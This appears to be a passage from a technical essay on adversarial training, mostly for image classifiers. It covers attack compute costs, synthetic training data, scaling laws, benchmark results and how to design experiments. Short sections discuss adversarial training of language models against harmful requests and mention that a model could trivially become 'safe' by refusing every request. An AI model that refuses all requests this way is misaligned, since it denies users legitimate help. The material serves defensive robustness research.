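CAT needs its second loss because a model could otherwise become safe against harmful requests by refusing every request. Xhonneux and Günnemann also propose CAPO, an adversarial version of IPO that needs no separate data on useful behaviour. IPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It measures changes relative to the original model and aims for a limited preference for the better answer, which presumably keeps the model from drifting too far. The in-context-learning work also changes the training side by adding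 a regularisation term derived from its theory, and reports a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

For image classifiers, training and testing usually share one perturbation set, so researchers can ask how close an attack comes to the maximum loss within that set. Text has no agreed perturbation set. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists synonyms, typos, and inserted or deleted words among the changes used in training, and notes that adversarial training strengthens models against the types of attack they trained on. None of these changes has a natural $\epsilon$, and a harmful request can also be completely rephrased without changing its purpose.

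The embedding ball doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the nearest other token lies at distance 1 from the current one and training allows shifts of up to 0.5. The ball then contains no other token, so even a perfect search inside it would never test a real substitution. A larger ball would include some substitutions but also many more vectors that correspond to no text, and training on it could make the model less useful. Inserting a word changes the number of embeddings, so no ball around the original sequence contains the result.

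Replacing a text search with embedding attacks therefore changes the perturbation set as well as the quality of the search. More attack steps inside the wrong set may not help, as with image networks trained on one norm and attacked in another. If a model trained this way fails against a text attack, the cause could be a weak search, the wrong set or a badly chosen training loss. To separate these explanations, one could fix the embedding radius and the losses, vary only the number of attack steps, and test every model on the same text attacks.

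Researchers can restore a precise definition by narrowing the problem, for instance by only allowing words to be replaced with listed synonyms. They can then compute bounds again, but the bounding methods can rank differently than they do on images. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests interval bounds on models that process long sequences. On two Mamba-type models, CROWN-IBP certified 9%, while plain IBP certified 46% and 51%.

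## How should a defence designer divide effort and compute between the two halves?

Tuning the weight update and adding training images usually raise robustness the most, as long as the training attack is strong enough to avoid masked gradients. Once the attack is that strong, extra attack steps help about as much as spending the same compute on a larger network or longer training.

### What an attack step costs

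PGD-10 needs 11 forward-backward passes per weight update (ten for the attack and one for the update), 5.5 times as many as the 2 needed with a one-step attack. In the FastAT Benchmark, however, PGD-AT took only 3.6 times as long as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 (6,954 seconds versus 1,941).

Part of the difference arises because a weight update takes more compute than an attack step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counted the arithmetic operations in each part of training. An attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, so its backward pass takes about as much work as a forward pass. A weight update's backward pass takes about twice as much. PGD-10 training therefore needs the equivalent of 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 forward passes per update and one-step training needs 2 + 3 = 5, which lowers the ratio to 4.6.

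Loading images and averaging weights take the same time whatever the attack. If this work took as long as two forward passes, the ratio would be 25/7, or 3.6. The number of attack steps, which Pan and Yao don't include in their list of training settings, could also explain the gap. With seven steps, the ratio would be 17/5, or 3.4.

TRADES takes more computation than standard adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 27 forward passes per TRADES update when the attack has ten steps, nine times as many as in non-adversarial training. The attack accounts for 21 of the 27.

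### What else the same compute could do

A designer who switches from PGD to a good one-step attack can train networks about 3.6 times as fast. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied network size and training length and also reported training speeds. The table sets their results beside two other comparisons on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the share of errors under AutoAttack that each change removed.

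| Change | Compute | AutoAttack accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM to PGD-AT-WA, ResNet-18 | 3.6× | 47.77% to 50.49% | 5% |
| Longer training, ViT-B | 3× | 71.31% to 72.52% | 4% |
| Larger network, ViT-B to ViT-L | 3.3× | 71.31% to 72.17% | 3% |
| ViT-L with five times as many epochs | 16× | 71.31% to 74.97% | 13% |
| Larger WideResNet and more images | About 5× or more | 71.59% to 73.71% | 7% |

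The last row comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. Its compute ratio is an estimate based on their rule that training takes about 7,822 operations per weight per image.

By this measure, multi-step search is a reasonable use of compute. But the first row describes a small network trained without extra images, while the others describe large networks trained on millions of synthetic ones. All the large runs also used ten attack steps, so they don't show what a one-step attack would achieve at that scale.

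Tuning is a better use of the saved time. Trying three values of weight decay takes three training runs, and in Pang and colleagues' experiments, the best value scored almost six points higher than the worst.

### Training images and network size

Extra training images have raised robustness more than most changes to either half. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists several versions of WideResNet-70-16 trained for CIFAR-10. The synthetic images in the table come from diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

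| Additional training images | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, newer diffusion model | 2023 | 70.69% |

Image quality seems to matter as well as quantity, since the 2023 network used half as many synthetic images as the one above it and did better. The training recipes differ in other ways too, so not all of the 13-point rise comes from the images.

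Wu, Song and colleagues varied only the proportion of synthetic images. With a ViT-B network, accuracy under PGD-40 rose from 56.85% with only the original images to 73.77% when 90% were synthetic. This gain probably overstates the benefit, because they trained for 1,000 epochs without early stopping, long enough for the network with only the 50,000 original images to overfit.

Network size also makes a large difference when there are enough images. Three networks from 2021 trained with the same 100 million synthetic images reached 58.50% (PreActResNet-18), 63.38% (WideResNet-28-10) and 66.10% (WideResNet-70-16).

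To find the best balance between images and network size, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For images of a given quality, they modelled the loss as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. The other symbols are fitted constants. With good images, the best use of ten times as much compute is a network about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. With the worst images they tested, it is a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images, because additional poor images help less.

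The earlier record network was too large for its compute budget. With the same budget, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with the older network's 70.69% with 267 million.

### The best results so far

Wu, Song and colleagues' ViT-L has the highest CIFAR-10 result, classifying 74.97% of attacked images and 95.76% of unaltered ones correctly. The top entry on RobustBench in spring 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, reached 73.71% on attacked images. Both groups trained with TRADES and a ten-step attack, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019. Most of the progress since then must have come from images, network size and other training settings.

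*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a best result of 59.68% on ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255. The model is a Swin-L, another type of vision transformer.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that CIFAR-10 accuracy would level off near 90% however much compute was added. Three members of their team classified the 2,629 altered test images that fooled the best network. Their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, assuming that people would get all the other images right. Using these answers and those of GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, they judged 727 of the images invalid because the alteration had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class.

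Three people from the same team are a small sample, but invalid images come from the perturbation set, so neither a better attack nor a better update can fix the problem. Early results in the same study suggest that training attacks also create invalid images, in which case a stronger attack could train the network on wrong labels.

### Do synthetic images inflate the scores?

A network could score well on a benchmark because its training images closely resemble the test images. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RobustBench* that large synthetic datasets contain images much more similar to the CIFAR-10 test set than the original training images are. The test images with the closest synthetic matches also benefited most. Training on only the most similar synthetic images, such as the top 1%, could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

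This is a serious objection to treating leaderboard gains as general progress, though it doesn't show that the gains are false. A perfect image generator would produce pictures from the same distribution as the test set, and a large enough sample would include some close matches. The benefit would be real for a network meant for very similar images, but a network that has to handle unfamiliar images might gain much less. Even 1% of 50 million images is still 500,000, ten times the original training set, and selecting them requires access to the test images.

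Researchers could help settle the matter by removing the closest matches, retraining and measuring how far robustness falls. Replacing the removed images with an equal number of less similar ones would keep dataset size from affecting the result. Until then, comparing attacks or losses is safer than comparing datasets, because every network can train on the same images.

### An order of work

The designer should begin with the perturbation set, since training only on the infinity norm left most of the networks described earlier vulnerable to the 1-norm attack. The designer should also look at some altered images to check that people still recognise them at the chosen $\epsilon$.

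The next task is to find the attack that uses the least compute without leading to masking. A one-step attack with wide starting noise is a good candidate, but one or two more steps can be worthwhile. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), training with a two-step attack raised the robust accuracy of XCiT-L12, a large transformer, from a disappointing 43.78% to 47.60% on ImageNet. By the count above, the second step adds about 40% to the compute of one-step training. *Generalist++* (2025) uses three attack steps instead of ten on ImageNet to save compute. Running AutoAttack on a sample of held-out images during training would reveal masking before the designer does much tuning.

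Once the attack is sound, the designer can choose the images and network, then tune the weight decay, learning rate, averaging and checkpoint. Settings from earlier papers may not suit a different network or dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.3 for up to 10 million images but 0.1 for 300 million. Wu, Song and colleagues found that replacing SGD with Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of its momentum, barely changed a WideResNet's robustness (67.42% against 67.31%). But a ViT-B trained with SGD reached only 75.06% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 94.35% with Lion. Yan and colleagues had obtained their best ViT-B result with SGD, so the settings probably matter as much as the choice of optimiser.

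The designer should wait until then to test whether more attack steps or a new loss is worth the extra computation, and should compare each with a longer run or a larger network that uses the same total compute. In the time that ten PGD runs take in the FastAT Benchmark, the designer could do 17 one-step runs for tuning and five PGD runs to check the best settings. This works only if settings that suit the one-step attack also suit PGD. Pang and colleagues' results are encouraging, because the higher weight decay helped training with both attacks, though by different amounts.

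### When a different order would be better

Some low-compute attacks that work elsewhere fail on certain data, as N-FGSM did on Teymourian and colleagues' medical images. Tuning with such an attack could favour settings that hide the failure, so starting with a multi-step attack and reducing the number of steps later would be better. This approach is also better if a collapse would be dangerous and nobody will check each new training run carefully.

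A designer with plenty of compute but few images might also start with PGD-10. Using fewer attack steps would save compute, but the designer would have fewer good uses for it, because longer training would mostly increase robust overfitting.

A designer should try a new loss earlier if it makes a weak attack sufficient. The output penalties in several one-step methods seem to do this, and trying one takes less computation than running ten attack steps.

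For language models, it may be impossible to define the perturbation set in advance. The designer then has to keep looking for new kinds of attack and revising the set, so searching for attacks becomes a larger part of the work. For defences that need a formal proof, the designer must instead choose a bound that the weight update can optimise.

### An experiment to attribute a gain to one half

Suppose a new method changes both the attack and the training loss, and its robust accuracy is two points higher than that of the old method. To find out why, train networks with all four combinations of the old and new attacks ($a_0$ and $a_1$) and the old and new losses ($l_0$ and $l_1$). If $R(a, l)$ is the average robust accuracy of a combination, then

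$$I = [R(a_1, l_1) - R(a_0, l_1)] - [R(a_1, l_0) - R(a_0, l_0)]$$

measures how much the benefit of the new attack depends on the loss. For example, suppose the old method scores 50.0%, the new attack alone 50.4%, the new loss alone 50.3%, and both together 52.0%. The new attack adds 0.4 points with the old loss and 1.7 with the new one, so $I$ is 1.3. Most of the gain comes from combining the two changes, and crediting either half with all of it would be wrong.

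All four combinations should use the same network, images and training $\epsilon$, because a difference in any of these could produce the gain. Each should also get the same number of tuning trials, scored on images outside the test set. Otherwise the new method may win only because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

Two methods can train for the same length of time, measured in updates, and use different amounts of compute. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with others under matched networks, data and schedules. But the method also generates a second altered copy of each image, one that makes the network *more* confident in the correct class, and this presumably takes extra passes. The experiment should therefore compare methods at equal numbers of weight updates, to show what the new method adds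 to each update, and at equal total compute, to show whether the compute would have been better used elsewhere.

Repeating each combination with several random seeds separates real effects from chance. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, as in Gowal and colleagues' baseline, five seeds per combination give $I$ a standard error of about 0.2. Averages can mislead when some runs collapse. ELLE, a one-step method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.46% in the FastAT Benchmark with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give those figures. The results should list every run and count collapses separately.

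The final test has to include attacks adapted to the defence, or masking could look like robustness. RobustBench has two good examples, both of which added something to an existing robust network:

| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator that reduces variation in internal features | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Block based on differential equations | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

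Both additions seemed to improve robustness, but both networks scored below the originals under adapted attacks. The decisive attack on the block based on differential equations used perturbations computed on the original network. A fair experiment would run the same adapted attacks on all four combinations, since testing only the new method more severely would bias the result against it.

To help explain a gain from a new loss function, a designer can also freeze the weights at several points during training and compare the loss reached by the training attack with that reached by a long PGD attack with many restarts. If the new loss function narrows this gap, it may work by making the inner search more accurate, as GradAlign does. If the gap stays the same while robustness improves, a better search is an unlikely explanation.

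With ten tuning trials and five final runs per combination, the experiment needs 60 training runs. If one attack takes as long as N-FGSM and the other as long as PGD-AT, training would take about 74 hours on one GPU like Pan and Yao's. That excludes any extra passes for the new loss, the equal-compute comparison and the final tests.
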